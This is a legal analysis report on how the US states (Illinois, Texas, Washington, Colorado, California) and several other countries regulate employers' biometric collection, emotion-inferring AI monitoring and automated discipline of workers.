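Suppose an employer has 500 workers who scan their fingers four times a day to clock in and out of work and lunch, and it has no releases from them. Over 250 working days, they would make 500,000 scans. The employer would owe $500 million at $1,000 per scan, or $500,000 at $1,000 per person. If the violations were reckless, the totals would be $2.5 billion and $2.5 million.

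The higher figures became a real threat in 2023, when the Illinois Supreme Court held in a case against the restaurant chain White Castle that every scan creates a separate claim. *Steps For Employers After 7th Circ. BIPA Retroactivity Ruling* (Duffy, Ortiz and Moore, 2026) reports that one estimate of the damages in that case exceeded $17 billion. The court acknowledged the problem and invited lawmakers to address it. Since 2 August 2024, BIPA has allowed a worker "at most, one recovery" when an employer repeatedly collects the same identifier from her by the same method. The same limit applies to repeated disclosures to the same recipient.

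Even with the limit, an employer could owe more than one payment per worker. If the employer also sent the fingerprint templates to a payroll firm and a cloud host without permission, it could owe another $500,000 for each recipient, for a total of $1.5 million. Duffy and colleagues, lawyers at a business law firm, also note that the amendment doesn't expressly limit damages for keeping data too long, profiting from it or failing to protect it.

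The amendment did not specify whether it applied to lawsuits already under way. Several Illinois state courts held in 2024 that it didn't, while at least two federal courts held that it did, according to Sidley's *Biometric Litigation Risks Endure Even Post BIPA Amendment*. In one of the federal cases, Gregg v. Central Transport, the court applied the limit in November 2024 and then refused to apply it in March 2025.

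On 1 April 2026 the Seventh Circuit, the federal appeals court for Illinois and two neighbouring states, decided three of these cases together as Clay v. Union Pacific. It held that the limit applies to pending cases because the amendment changed only the damages, not the standards of liability, according to the Illinois State Bar Association's *Clay v. Union Pacific Railroad Company* (2026). Reginald Clay, a truck driver, alleged that he had to scan his fingerprints about 1,500 times to enter and leave the railway's facilities. At $5,000 per scan, he could have sought $7.5 million. He can now recover at most $5,000 for those scans, unless he proves larger losses.

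Illinois state courts don't have to follow that decision, because the federal judges were only predicting how the Illinois Supreme Court would rule. Many federal cases must also involve more than $75,000, and some claims may now be too small to stay in federal court. Clay's case could therefore move to a state court, where the judge could disagree with the ruling that reduced the amount at stake.

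The per-scan total was out of proportion to the harm, since an employer learns almost nothing from the five-hundredth scan that it didn't learn from the first. Even the smaller sum is a much better deterrent than the €200 the German employee received over the Workday transfer. A company facing a $500,000 claim might well buy swipe cards instead. Duffy and colleagues advise employers to consider a non-biometric alternative, or to drop a biometric system whose benefits don't justify the burden of complying.

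### Texas, Washington and Colorado

Texas's 2009 biometric law lists nearly the same identifiers as BIPA. An employer must inform workers and get their consent, but neither has to be in writing. Only the state's attorney general can sue, for up to $25,000 per violation. If a court counted one violation for each of 500 workers, the maximum would be $12.5 million, far more than in Illinois. The attorney general has used the law mostly against large technology companies. In 2024 Meta agreed to pay $1.4 billion over its use of face recognition on users' photographs.

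Washington's 2017 law has a wider definition that includes any unique biological pattern used to identify a person. But it restricts companies only when they enrol such data in a database for a "commercial purpose", which essentially means passing it on for unrelated marketing, and it excludes security uses. It therefore doesn't cover an ordinary biometric time clock. The state's later My Health My Data Act covers gait and typing patterns that contain identifying information, and lets people sue, but it doesn't protect anyone acting in an employment context. A customer who tries a headset in a Seattle shop may therefore have rights over her gait data that the shop assistant who demonstrates it doesn't have.

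Colorado has gone furthest in regulating what an employer can insist on. Since 1 July 2025 its privacy law has covered employees' biometric identifiers, including behavioural patterns that can be processed to identify someone. An employer may make consent a condition of employment only for these purposes:

- giving access to secure places, equipment and software
- recording when the working day starts and ends, and breaks of more than 30 minutes
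- improving or monitoring the safety or security of the workplace or its staff
- protecting the public in an emergency.

The employer can't rely on the first purpose to keep data that tracks where employees are or how long they spend in a program. For other uses, it can ask for consent but may not punish a refusal, unless an employee would reasonably expect the use from her job. Only the attorney general and district attorneys can enforce these rules.

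The technician's movement recording probably counts as a biometric identifier in Colorado, because it could identify her. Her company could require her to log in with an iris scan. It could also argue that recording her on a high-voltage course improves workplace safety, and Colorado's wording is broad enough to make that argument credible. Using the same recording to decide her bonus would be much harder to justify under any of the four purposes.

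| State law | Does it cover headset movement data? | Can an employer insist on consent? | Can a worker sue? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois (2008) | Probably not | Yes | Yes |
| Texas (2009) | Probably not | The law doesn't forbid it | No |
| Washington (2017) | Rarely at work | Most workplace uses don't need consent | No |
| Colorado (from 2025) | Probably | For listed purposes and uses expected in the job | No |

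Colorado has the best list and Illinois the best enforcement. No state in the table combines them.

### California's privacy act and its rules on automated decisions

California's general privacy law, the California Consumer Privacy Act, has applied fully to employees since an exemption expired at the start of 2023. An employee can find out what data her employer holds, get a copy, correct it, ask for its deletion, stop its sale and limit some uses of sensitive data. The Act's definition of biometric information includes gait and typing patterns that contain identifying information and are used to establish identity. A movement recording is therefore more likely to qualify in California than in Illinois.

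The act doesn't cover government employers or most small firms, and employees can sue only over certain data breaches. The state's privacy agency handles most other violations. In September 2025 it fined the retailer Tractor Supply $1.35 million, partly for failing to tell job applicants about their rights.

The agency has also written rules on automated decisions, which businesses must follow from 1 January 2027. They apply when software replaces, or substantially replaces, a person in decisions such as hiring, pay, promotion and dismissal. They don't apply if a supervisor weighs the software's score before deciding, but they do if the supervisor simply approves every score. The employer must tell workers beforehand, explain the decision if they ask, and in many cases let them opt out. It doesn't have to offer the opt-out if workers can appeal to a person with the authority to change the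 result.

Separate anti-discrimination rules have applied to automated systems in employment since 1 October 2025 (CDF Labor Law, 2026). According to the rules, software that measures reaction time may discriminate against people with certain disabilities. If a disability causes the technician's four-second pause and the pause lowers her score, her employer may have to adjust the test for her.

### Four laws signed on one day

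California Governor Gavin Newsom signed four laws about AI and monitoring at work on 30 September 2026. He said the state had to do more "in the absence of federal leadership", according to ABC News' *California Gov. Gavin Newsom signs laws to protect workers from AI risks* (2026).

| Law | Main effect | Applies from |
|---|---|---|
| AB 1883 | Bans AI monitoring tools that infer emotions or collect neural data | 1 January 2027 |
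| AB 1331 | Bans monitoring in workplace bathrooms | 1 January 2027 |
| SB 951 | Requires more detail in notices of mass layoffs caused by AI | 1 January 2027 |
| SB 947 | Bans discipline or dismissal based solely on software | 1 July 2027 |

AB 1331 was narrowed considerably before it became law. A 2025 draft described in the Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 1331* covered bathrooms, locker rooms, changing areas, break rooms, lactation spaces and cafeterias. The enacted text in GovBuddy's *AB 1331* (2026) covers only bathrooms, although an older California law already bans audio and video recording in locker and changing rooms. Employees have the right to leave monitoring devices, such as smart glasses, outside the bathroom. If an employee chooses to wear them inside, her employer hasn't broken this law, and it doesn't protect coworkers who are in the room with her. The employer may also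 log each entry and exit, which reveals how long an employee spent inside even if she left her devices at the door.

SB 951 adds to an existing duty to give 60 days' notice of mass layoffs. According to the text in GovBuddy's *SB 951* (2026), if AI or other automation is a substantial cause of the layoffs, the employer must state how many jobs it is cutting for that reason, which tasks it will automate and what type of system it will use. Staff whose keystrokes helped train the system replacing them, as some Meta employees might fear, would learn which of their tasks it was taking over. The employer doesn't have to disclose in the notice whose data trained the system.

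### When software recommends dismissal

SB 947 gives the technician more protection. Its definition of an automated system includes scores produced by ordinary data analytics, so it covers the activity score on her laptop even if no AI is involved. From July 2027, an employer may not discipline or dismiss someone solely because of such a score. If the employer relies primarily on a score, a person must corroborate the decision, and the employer must tell the employee in writing that it used the system. She can then ask for a description of the data about her. Employers also may not use these systems to infer protected traits such as disability or religion, or to predict who will exercise legal rights and then punish them.

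The duty to corroborate is weaker than it sounds, because the text in GovBuddy's *SB 947* (2026) lets the reviewer use the same data that produced the score. A reviewer who checked the low score of the hotel housekeeper without clean towels against her room-by-room timings would confirm that she was slow. To learn why, the reviewer would have to speak to her or to the laundry, and SB 947 lists witness interviews only as an option.

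"Primarily" also leaves room for dispute, since an employer can describe a score as one factor among several. To help workers, lawmakers put the burden of proof on the employer once somebody shows that it used the system in such a decision. The employer must then prove either that it didn't rely primarily on the output or that it followed the rules.

The law doesn't cover promotion, pay or hiring. Newsom had vetoed a broader bill in 2025 that covered hiring and promotion, objecting that it imposed "unfocused notification requirements" on businesses using even innocuous tools, HR Dive reported. If the technician loses her high-voltage work for failing the VR course but keeps her job, her employer could argue that it hasn't disciplined her.

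### Reading AB 1883 closely

AB 1883 is the nearest American equivalent to the EU's ban on emotion recognition at work. According to the text in GovBuddy's *AB 1883* (2026), an employer may not use a monitoring tool that uses AI on employees to recognise, infer or predict "an individual's emotional state", or to collect neural data. The definition of a monitoring tool is very broad and includes any device that helps collect data about employees' activities, communications or bodies. Public employers must also comply.

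The emotion ban is broader than its European counterpart in one respect, because the text doesn't limit it to biometric data, although ABC News describes it that way. An employer that used AI to infer the technician's anger from the words of her emails would probably break AB 1883, whereas the European Commission thinks the EU ban doesn't cover text. The phrase "an individual's" might even protect customers when one tool analyses both sides of a call. The law doesn't define an emotional state, however. Anger is one and tiredness probably isn't, but a court may have to decide whether stress, boredom and lack of confidence count.

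**The safety clause** is the worst-drafted part. It allows an employer to use a monitoring tool "to ensure safety, or otherwise if it does not meet the specifications" of the banned uses. There are two ways to read this:

1. The condition after "if" applies only to "otherwise". An employer may then use AI to infer emotions or collect neural data as long as its purpose is safety.
2. The condition applies to the whole phrase. A safety tool is then legal only if it does neither of the banned things, and the clause adds nothing to the ban.

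When the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection examined the bill in April 2026, it described a headband, sold by the company Wenco, that measures brainwaves to warn mine workers when they are getting tired (*AB 1883*, 2026). Customers own the data, which the system stores in the cloud. If the headband uses AI, the first reading would allow it and the second would ban it.

The bill's history supports both readings. The second clearly applied to an earlier draft, which allowed safety tools only if their AI made no inferences about emotions and didn't use neural data. Lawmakers deleted that condition, so an employer could argue that they meant to change the result. The official summary of the draft that introduced the present wording also described an exemption for tools used "to ensure safety", but the next draft's summary dropped that description while the clause stayed the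 same (successive versions in CalMatters, *AB 1883*, 2026). The law firm Barnes & Thornburg (2026) adopts the second reading without discussing the first.

The first reading fits the grammar slightly better and gives the clause some effect. But it would also leave a large gap in protection, because the clause doesn't require the danger to be specific or the tool to be necessary, as the European Commission does. An employer could install the VR stress meter, call it a safety measure and face little further scrutiny under this law. Until a court decides, a cautious employer would assume the second reading is right.

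It is unclear whether AB 1883 covers **muscle-reading wristbands**. The bill defines neural data as information from "measuring the activity of an employee's central or peripheral nervous system", provided that it is "not inferred from nonneural information". An employer could argue that Meta's band measures muscles, not nerves, so any conclusion about the nerves is inferred from nonneural data. The opposing argument is that the muscle signals are useful because they reflect the nerve signals that control the muscles. Meta's name for the product, the Neural Band, also weakens the employer's argument.

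Even if the signals are neural data, the rule applies only if the employer uses the tool to collect them. A technician who pinches her fingers to turn a page is controlling a device, and if the band discards the signals at once, her employer isn't collecting anything in the ordinary sense. The employer would have a much weaker case if it stored the signals to measure tension in her hand. Offering buttons or voice commands instead of the band would avoid the question.

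### What lawmakers removed, and who can enforce the rest

The April draft would also have banned inferences from a worker's gait and limited face recognition to unlocking devices and secure areas. A later version banned face recognition only for decisions to discipline or dismiss workers, and lawmakers then removed the limits on both technologies. They also removed independent contractors from the bill's coverage, which excludes many people who drive for apps. An employer in California can therefore still use AI to study its warehouse workers' gait, although from July 2027 SB 947 will forbid it to use an automated system to infer a disability from gait.

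A smaller deletion may matter just as much. One draft banned AI tools "capable of" recognising emotions, while the final law bans only using tools to recognise emotions. A call centre can therefore keep software with an emotion feature as long as it leaves the feature off. This is reasonable because vendors bundle many functions together, but agents can't see for themselves which ones are on.

She also has few ways to act on a suspicion. Amendments in the Senate Appropriations Committee removed workers' right to sue, according to the California Hospital Association's *Bill Tracker*. The state's labor commissioner and public prosecutors can enforce the law, but another late change made enforcement optional for the commissioner by replacing "shall" with "may". After the vote, the California Farm Bureau told its members in *Legislature Passes Workplace Technology Restraints, Tech Displacement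 Notice Bills* (2026) that employees could sue, but the enacted text does not contain that provision.

However, one sentence in the law still provides that "an employee, the Labor Commissioner, or a public prosecutor" may recover a penalty. That sentence may be left over from the earlier draft, since lawmakers deleted the paragraph that let employees sue for the penalty. California also has a general law that lets employees sue for some labour-law penalties on the state's behalf. Workers' lawyers will probably test both routes.

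The maximum penalty is $500 per violation, and Barnes & Thornburg point out that the total depends on whether violations are counted by employee, use or incident. If a call centre illegally analysed the emotions of 500 agents, each taking 40 calls a day for 250 days, the maximum would be $250,000 if violations were counted by agent, but $2.5 billion if each of the five million calls counted. California has repeated the drafting mistake that Illinois spent years correcting, although a court or the commissioner can set a penalty below the maximum.

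### The unions' case and the employers' case

The California Federation of Labor Unions, which sponsored AB 1883, argued that AI monitoring differs from older cameras because it combines live data with other records and draws conclusions that workers can't inspect. The committee's analysis quotes the federation's example of software that prompted call-centre staff at the insurers MetLife and Humana to sound happier or more receptive, and showed supervisors who had needed the most prompts. The federation also cited a company that claimed it could build a "union vulnerability index" to show which groups of workers were most likely to unionise. Oakland Privacy, a campaign group, added that California's privacy act was designed for consumers and leaves out public employees and staff at small companies.

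These are good reasons to ban inferring emotions, particularly given the weak evidence that software can do it. They are less relevant to neural data, where the federation described what vendors promise rather than what employers do. Banning a technology before it spreads is easier than removing it afterwards, but lawmakers who act that early have little experience of which uses workers might want.

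Business groups, including TechNet and the California Grocers Association, objected that the April draft would cover ordinary equipment. They argued that a security camera can't turn itself off during a strike, so it would inevitably identify workers engaged in protected activity. They wanted to keep tools that count the people in a building during an emergency, detect calls for help, warn of unsafe driving or study gait to organise a warehouse better. Local governments feared that courts would read the bill as banning badges and GPS trackers.

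Lawmakers addressed most of these objections by deleting the provisions in question. The Farm Bureau still described the bill that passed as "severely restraining" productivity monitoring and worksite access monitoring. That is wrong, because the enacted law restricts them only when a tool uses AI to infer emotions or collect neural data. An employer can still count keystrokes, film a loading dock and use facial recognition at the door.

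The groups' better remaining point is about tools that detect shouting. An employer may want an alert about an angry voice to protect a cashier from a violent customer. If courts adopt the narrow reading of the safety clause, the vendor would have to base the alarm on loudness or words such as "help". That might cause more false alarms at a noisy checkout, but it would also avoid creating a record of how angry the cashier sounded.

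## How do other countries regulate biometric collection at work?

Several countries outside Europe and the United States have also stopped relying on a worker's consent alone, but their rules differ. New Zealand requires employers to assess whether a scan is necessary and proportionate. India lets employers collect data without consent for employment purposes. Australia requires consent for biometric identification, and state surveillance acts and workplace safety law also apply. Canada's rules vary by province, and Quebec's are among the strictest. China limits face recognition where another method would work.

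| Place | May an employer require a scan? | Must it offer an alternative? | Does the rule reach a headset's movement or gaze data? |
|---|---|---|---|
| New Zealand | Yes, if the scan passes the test | No, but it must say whether one exists | Yes, if software uses the data to identify someone or infer, for example, attention |
| India | Probably, from May 2027 | No | Yes, as ordinary personal data |
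| Australia | Not without consent, where the Privacy Act applies | Not expressly | The biometric rule applies only if the data is for identification |
| Quebec | Not without express consent | The regulator expects it | Yes, through a separate rule on profiling |
| China | Not a face scan alone, if another method would work | Yes, for face recognition | Only the general privacy law does |

### New Zealand's four-part test

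The Office of the Privacy Commissioner's *Biometric Processing Privacy Code 2025* (2025) is a set of binding rules for companies and public bodies. It has applied to new biometric systems since 3 November 2025 and to those already running since 3 August 2026. An employer must satisfy four conditions before it collects anything:

1. It has a lawful purpose connected with its work.
2. The system is necessary, which means that it is effective and that no reasonable alternative would work as well with less risk to privacy.
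3. The employer has put reasonable safeguards in place.
4. It reasonably believes that the system is proportionate to its likely effects on people, including its cultural effects on Māori.

Under the fourth condition, a clear benefit to the public or the workers only has to outweigh the privacy risk, but a private benefit to the employer must outweigh it "to a substantial degree". A fatigue alarm that protects a driver therefore faces an easier test than a fingerprint clock that saves the payroll department a few hours.

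An employer that can't yet show a system is necessary may run a trial for up to six months and extend it once by up to six more. It could, for example, keep its paper attendance book alongside a fingerprint clock and compare the errors. The other three conditions apply from the first day of the trial.

In New Zealand, employers must tell workers whether there is an alternative to a biometric scan, but they don't have to provide one. The Office of the Privacy Commissioner's guide to the rules, *Biometric Processing Privacy Code* (2025), describes a hypothetical workplace where staff who handle very sensitive client records log in with a password and a fingerprint. They can refuse the fingerprint, but they then lose access to the records and may have to change jobs within the company. European regulators would probably consider that a detriment.

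The other workplace is a dangerous site that uses face recognition to check everyone who enters, with no opt-out. The guide accepts this because workers in protective suits would find cards awkward, and could forget them or lend them to someone untrained. The company promises to use the data only for safety and to delete each day's log once the site manager confirms that nothing went wrong. The safety case is good, but the company also decided that it needed "contactless" monitoring, and that requirement nearly rules out the alternatives before the company compares them. An employer with a less dangerous site could set the same requirement, but it would at least have to compare the alternatives, which Jeremy Lee's sawmill never did.

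### What the New Zealand code means for a headset

New Zealand's biometrics code defines biometric characteristics much more broadly than Illinois law does, including gestures, gait, eye movements and typing patterns. But the code applies only when a technological system analyses such data to identify people, verify who they are, or categorise them. Categorising includes inferring someone's health, mood, personality, intentions, tiredness or attention.

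For the technician's VR course, the result depends on who does the analysis:

- **Drawing the scene** is outside the code. The guide specifically mentions sharpening the image where the user is looking.
- **A replay that her trainer watches** is probably outside it too, because a person does most of the analysis. The general Privacy Act still applies.
- **Software that scores her attention** to the voltage indicator is probably covered. Her employer may use it only if an exception applies, such as a reasonable belief that it is necessary to reduce a risk to someone's life or health.

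The guide allows attention monitoring for people who operate heavy machinery but rejects it for measuring productivity in an office. The technician's training falls between the two, because she is working on a simulated cabinet and will face the danger only later, at a real one. If only she received the score, her employer could argue that the code doesn't cover the analysis, because it excludes analysis built into a commercial service "solely" to give people their own information or an immersive experience. That argument would fail if the score also went to her supervisor.

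The code restricts emotion detection more than the EU's AI Act does in one respect, because it protects customers as well as staff. In the guide's example of an ordinary call centre, the manager may not use software to detect agents' or callers' moods from their voices. Consent doesn't lift this restriction, but a serious threat to someone's life or health can. The code doesn't cover analysis of only the words people use, and the European Commission interprets the EU ban the same way.

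Consent lifts the restriction on inferring health information if the person has a genuine choice and nobody pressures her. The guide classes stress inferred from a voice as health information, so this exception could apply to the headset's stress meter. A vendor might therefore describe its meter as a health tool and ask the technician to consent. The employer would then have to prove that she could have refused, which is usually difficult.

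New Zealand's code excludes information about a person's brain activity or nervous system from its definition of biometric information. A headband that monitors miners' brainwaves for fatigue would therefore probably fall under the general Privacy Act alone, even though the code specifically protects information about how a person walks.

### India's exemption for employers

India's new privacy law makes consent the starting point for processing personal data but largely removes that requirement at work. Section 7(i) of *The Digital Personal Data Protection Act, 2023* (India Code, 2023) lets employers process personal data without consent "for the purposes of employment". They may also do so to protect themselves from loss or liability, for instance by preventing corporate espionage or keeping trade secrets confidential, and to provide a service or benefit that an employee has requested.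 The exemption covers both government and private employers, according to a Friedrich-Ebert-Stiftung publication.

The act has no separate category for biometric data, so a fingerprint, a gaze recording and a home address all get the same protection as personal data. This avoids the argument over whether headset data identifies anyone, but it also means an employer needs no stronger reason to collect a fingerprint than to collect an address.

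The scope of "the purposes of employment" is open to dispute. *Processing employee-related data* (2026), an analysis by the Indian law firm Economic Laws Practice, traces the phrase through earlier drafts. The 2018 and 2019 bills listed purposes, such as recruitment and checking attendance, and waived consent only where asking for it would be inappropriate or disproportionate. The 2022 bill covered purposes "related to" employment. The firm argues that the final wording requires a closer link to the job, and that courts are likely to also require necessity and proportionality, following the Supreme Court's 2017 Puttaswamy judgment on the right to privacy. On this reading, an employer could use staff data to pay salaries but would need consent to share it with affiliated companies for marketing.

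The argument about wording is weak, since the firm itself accepts that "of" can mean "related to". The constitutional argument is better, but a court would have to adopt it, because section 7(i) doesn't contain the word "necessary". The section on consent does contain it, and limits consent to the data that the stated purpose requires. Read literally, the act limits an employer's data collection more tightly when the employer asks for an employee's consent than when it doesn't.

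IT for Change, an Indian digital rights organisation, objects in *Rights Concerns Ignored in Data Law* that successive drafts of the law weakened the limits on what data can be used for. It fears that employers will use the exemption to monitor conversations between co-workers, which could make it harder for workers to organise. It wants the law to list the permitted purposes again.

Mishra, a law student, argues in *Eyes Everywhere*, an article on a think tank's blog, that the act's rights to notice, access, correction and erasure depend on consent, so they mostly disappear when an employer relies on section 7(i). The text of the act supports this. If the technician worked in India and her company scored her hesitation under that exemption, she would probably have no right under the act to see or correct the score.

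But section 8 requires employers to erase personal data when it no longer serves its purpose, so Mishra goes too far in suggesting that they could keep it indefinitely. They must also make sure that data is accurate and complete if they are likely to use it in a decision about someone. Employees can complain, first to the employer and then to the new Data Protection Board, but an employee who can't see her file will find it hard to show that it is wrong. The government may also exempt some companies, including startups, from the duties of accuracy and erasure.

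None of this applies yet. The wider duties and the penalties begin on 13 May 2027, according to *India opens consent manager registration with a ₹2 crore net worth floor* (Rijo, 2026). For now, India's older data rules treat biometric information collected for attendance as sensitive and require written or electronic consent (Chambers' legal guide *Data Protection and Privacy 2025*, 2025). Bar and Bench's *From Consent to Compliance* raises the question of whether employers will still need that consent where the new act doesn't demand it. The timetable suggests they won't, because the provision that removes the legal basis for the older rules starts on the same day as section 7(i). An Indian worker may therefore have a better legal ground for refusing a fingerprint scan in December 2026 than in June 2027.

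### Australia's three layers

Australia's federal Privacy Act lets employers collect biometric data for automated identification only if the worker consents and the collection is reasonably necessary. Lee won his case on that rule. The rule doesn't cover gaze data that a training app uses only to score a task, because the app isn't identifying anyone. The act exempts most businesses with a turnover of up to 3 million Australian dollars, and its exemption for employee records removes most of the protection once an employer holds the data.

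Parliament has so far reformed the act without changing this exemption. Since 10 June 2025, people have been able to sue over serious invasions of privacy that are intentional or reckless. From 10 December 2026, organisations must explain in their privacy policies when they use software to make, or substantially help to make, decisions that significantly affect people. An employer could argue that it need not mention a technician's results from an automated course, even if she fails, because they are employee records. In 2023 the government agreed in principle to give private-sector employees more protection, and left the details to consultation.

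In Australia, the rules also depend on the state where the employee works. New South Wales has had a Workplace Surveillance Act since 2005. It generally requires employers to give staff 14 days' written notice before monitoring them by camera, computer or tracking device. The notice must explain how the monitoring works and whether it is continuous, but the employer doesn't need anyone's agreement. The act probably covers headsets because they are computers that record what their users do, though lawmakers were thinking of email and web browsing. Queensland has no equivalent act. In Victoria, a parliamentary committee recommended a dedicated workplace surveillance law in May 2025.

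The third layer, workplace safety law, applies whatever kind of data the employer collects. Employers must protect workers' psychological health as far as is reasonably practicable, and consult them about risks. A scoring system that pushes people to work at an unsafe pace could breach that duty even if privacy law allows every measurement it uses. In November 2025 the New South Wales government introduced an amendment aimed at software that allocates or monitors work. Under the amendment, employers must consider whether such a system creates excessive workloads or unreasonable surveillance, and union officials have a way to inspect it.

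This approach is promising because it avoids having to define "biometric" and gives the inspection to someone other than the worker who is afraid to object. But safety law covers risks to health, and the average link between monitoring and stress is small. A regulator would therefore find it easier to challenge an impossible work target than a gaze recording stored unused on a server.

### Quebec and China

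Canada's federal privacy law covers employees only in federally regulated businesses, such as banks, airlines and telecoms companies. These employers may collect data without consent if they need it to manage the employment relationship, have told staff, and have a purpose that a reasonable person would consider appropriate. Several provinces have their own laws.

In Quebec, an employer that wants to verify identity with biometrics must notify the province's privacy regulator, the Commission d'accès à l'information, and get each person's express consent. The regulator expects the employer to offer another method to anyone who refuses. Even with consent, the employer must show that the scan is necessary. Australia also requires both consent and necessity.

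These biometric rules are about identity, but Quebec also regulates profiling, which its law defines to include analysing someone's work performance. Before an organisation collects data with technology capable of profiling, it must tell people that it is using such technology and how to activate the profiling function. A headset that scores the technician's gaze fits this description well. The rule implies that scoring stays off until someone turns it on, much like the recording switch that would make her consent more credible.

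China's Personal Information Protection Law treats biometric data as sensitive and allows employers to handle it only for a specific purpose and where sufficiently necessary. An employer doesn't need consent if the data is necessary for managing personnel under lawfully adopted workplace rules or a collective contract. Under separate measures in force since 1 June 2025, face recognition can't be the only way to verify someone if another method would achieve the same purpose, and a person who refuses it must get a reasonable and convenient alternative. An employer could still require staff to prove when they arrived, but would normally have to let those who refuse a face scan use a card. The measures cover only face recognition, so they don't help a worker who objects to eye tracking.

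### Which rules have changed what employers do?

The clearest decisions about actual workplaces come from Australia and Quebec. In Australia, a sawmill employee named Lee won his appeal over the company's fingerprint scanners. In 2024, Quebec's regulator ordered the printing company Transcontinental to stop using face recognition to control employees' access to its premises. In both cases, a card could have done the same job as the scan. Neither case involved movement or gaze data.

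New Zealand's code has applied to older systems for only four months, so for now its worked examples are a better guide than any enforcement record. China's limit on face recognition is in force, but the country's best-known dispute over the technology involved a visitor to a wildlife park rather than an employee.

India has protections in law, but most have no practical effect yet. The government invited applications for a chairperson and four members of the Data Protection Board in May 2026. According to an unnamed ministry official cited in Hindustan Times' *Six months on, Data Protection Board of India still without chairperson, members* (2026), the appointments were still not final on 14 November. Employers have until May 2027 to prepare for their new duties, and the government needs to appoint the board by then if it is to enforce them from the start.
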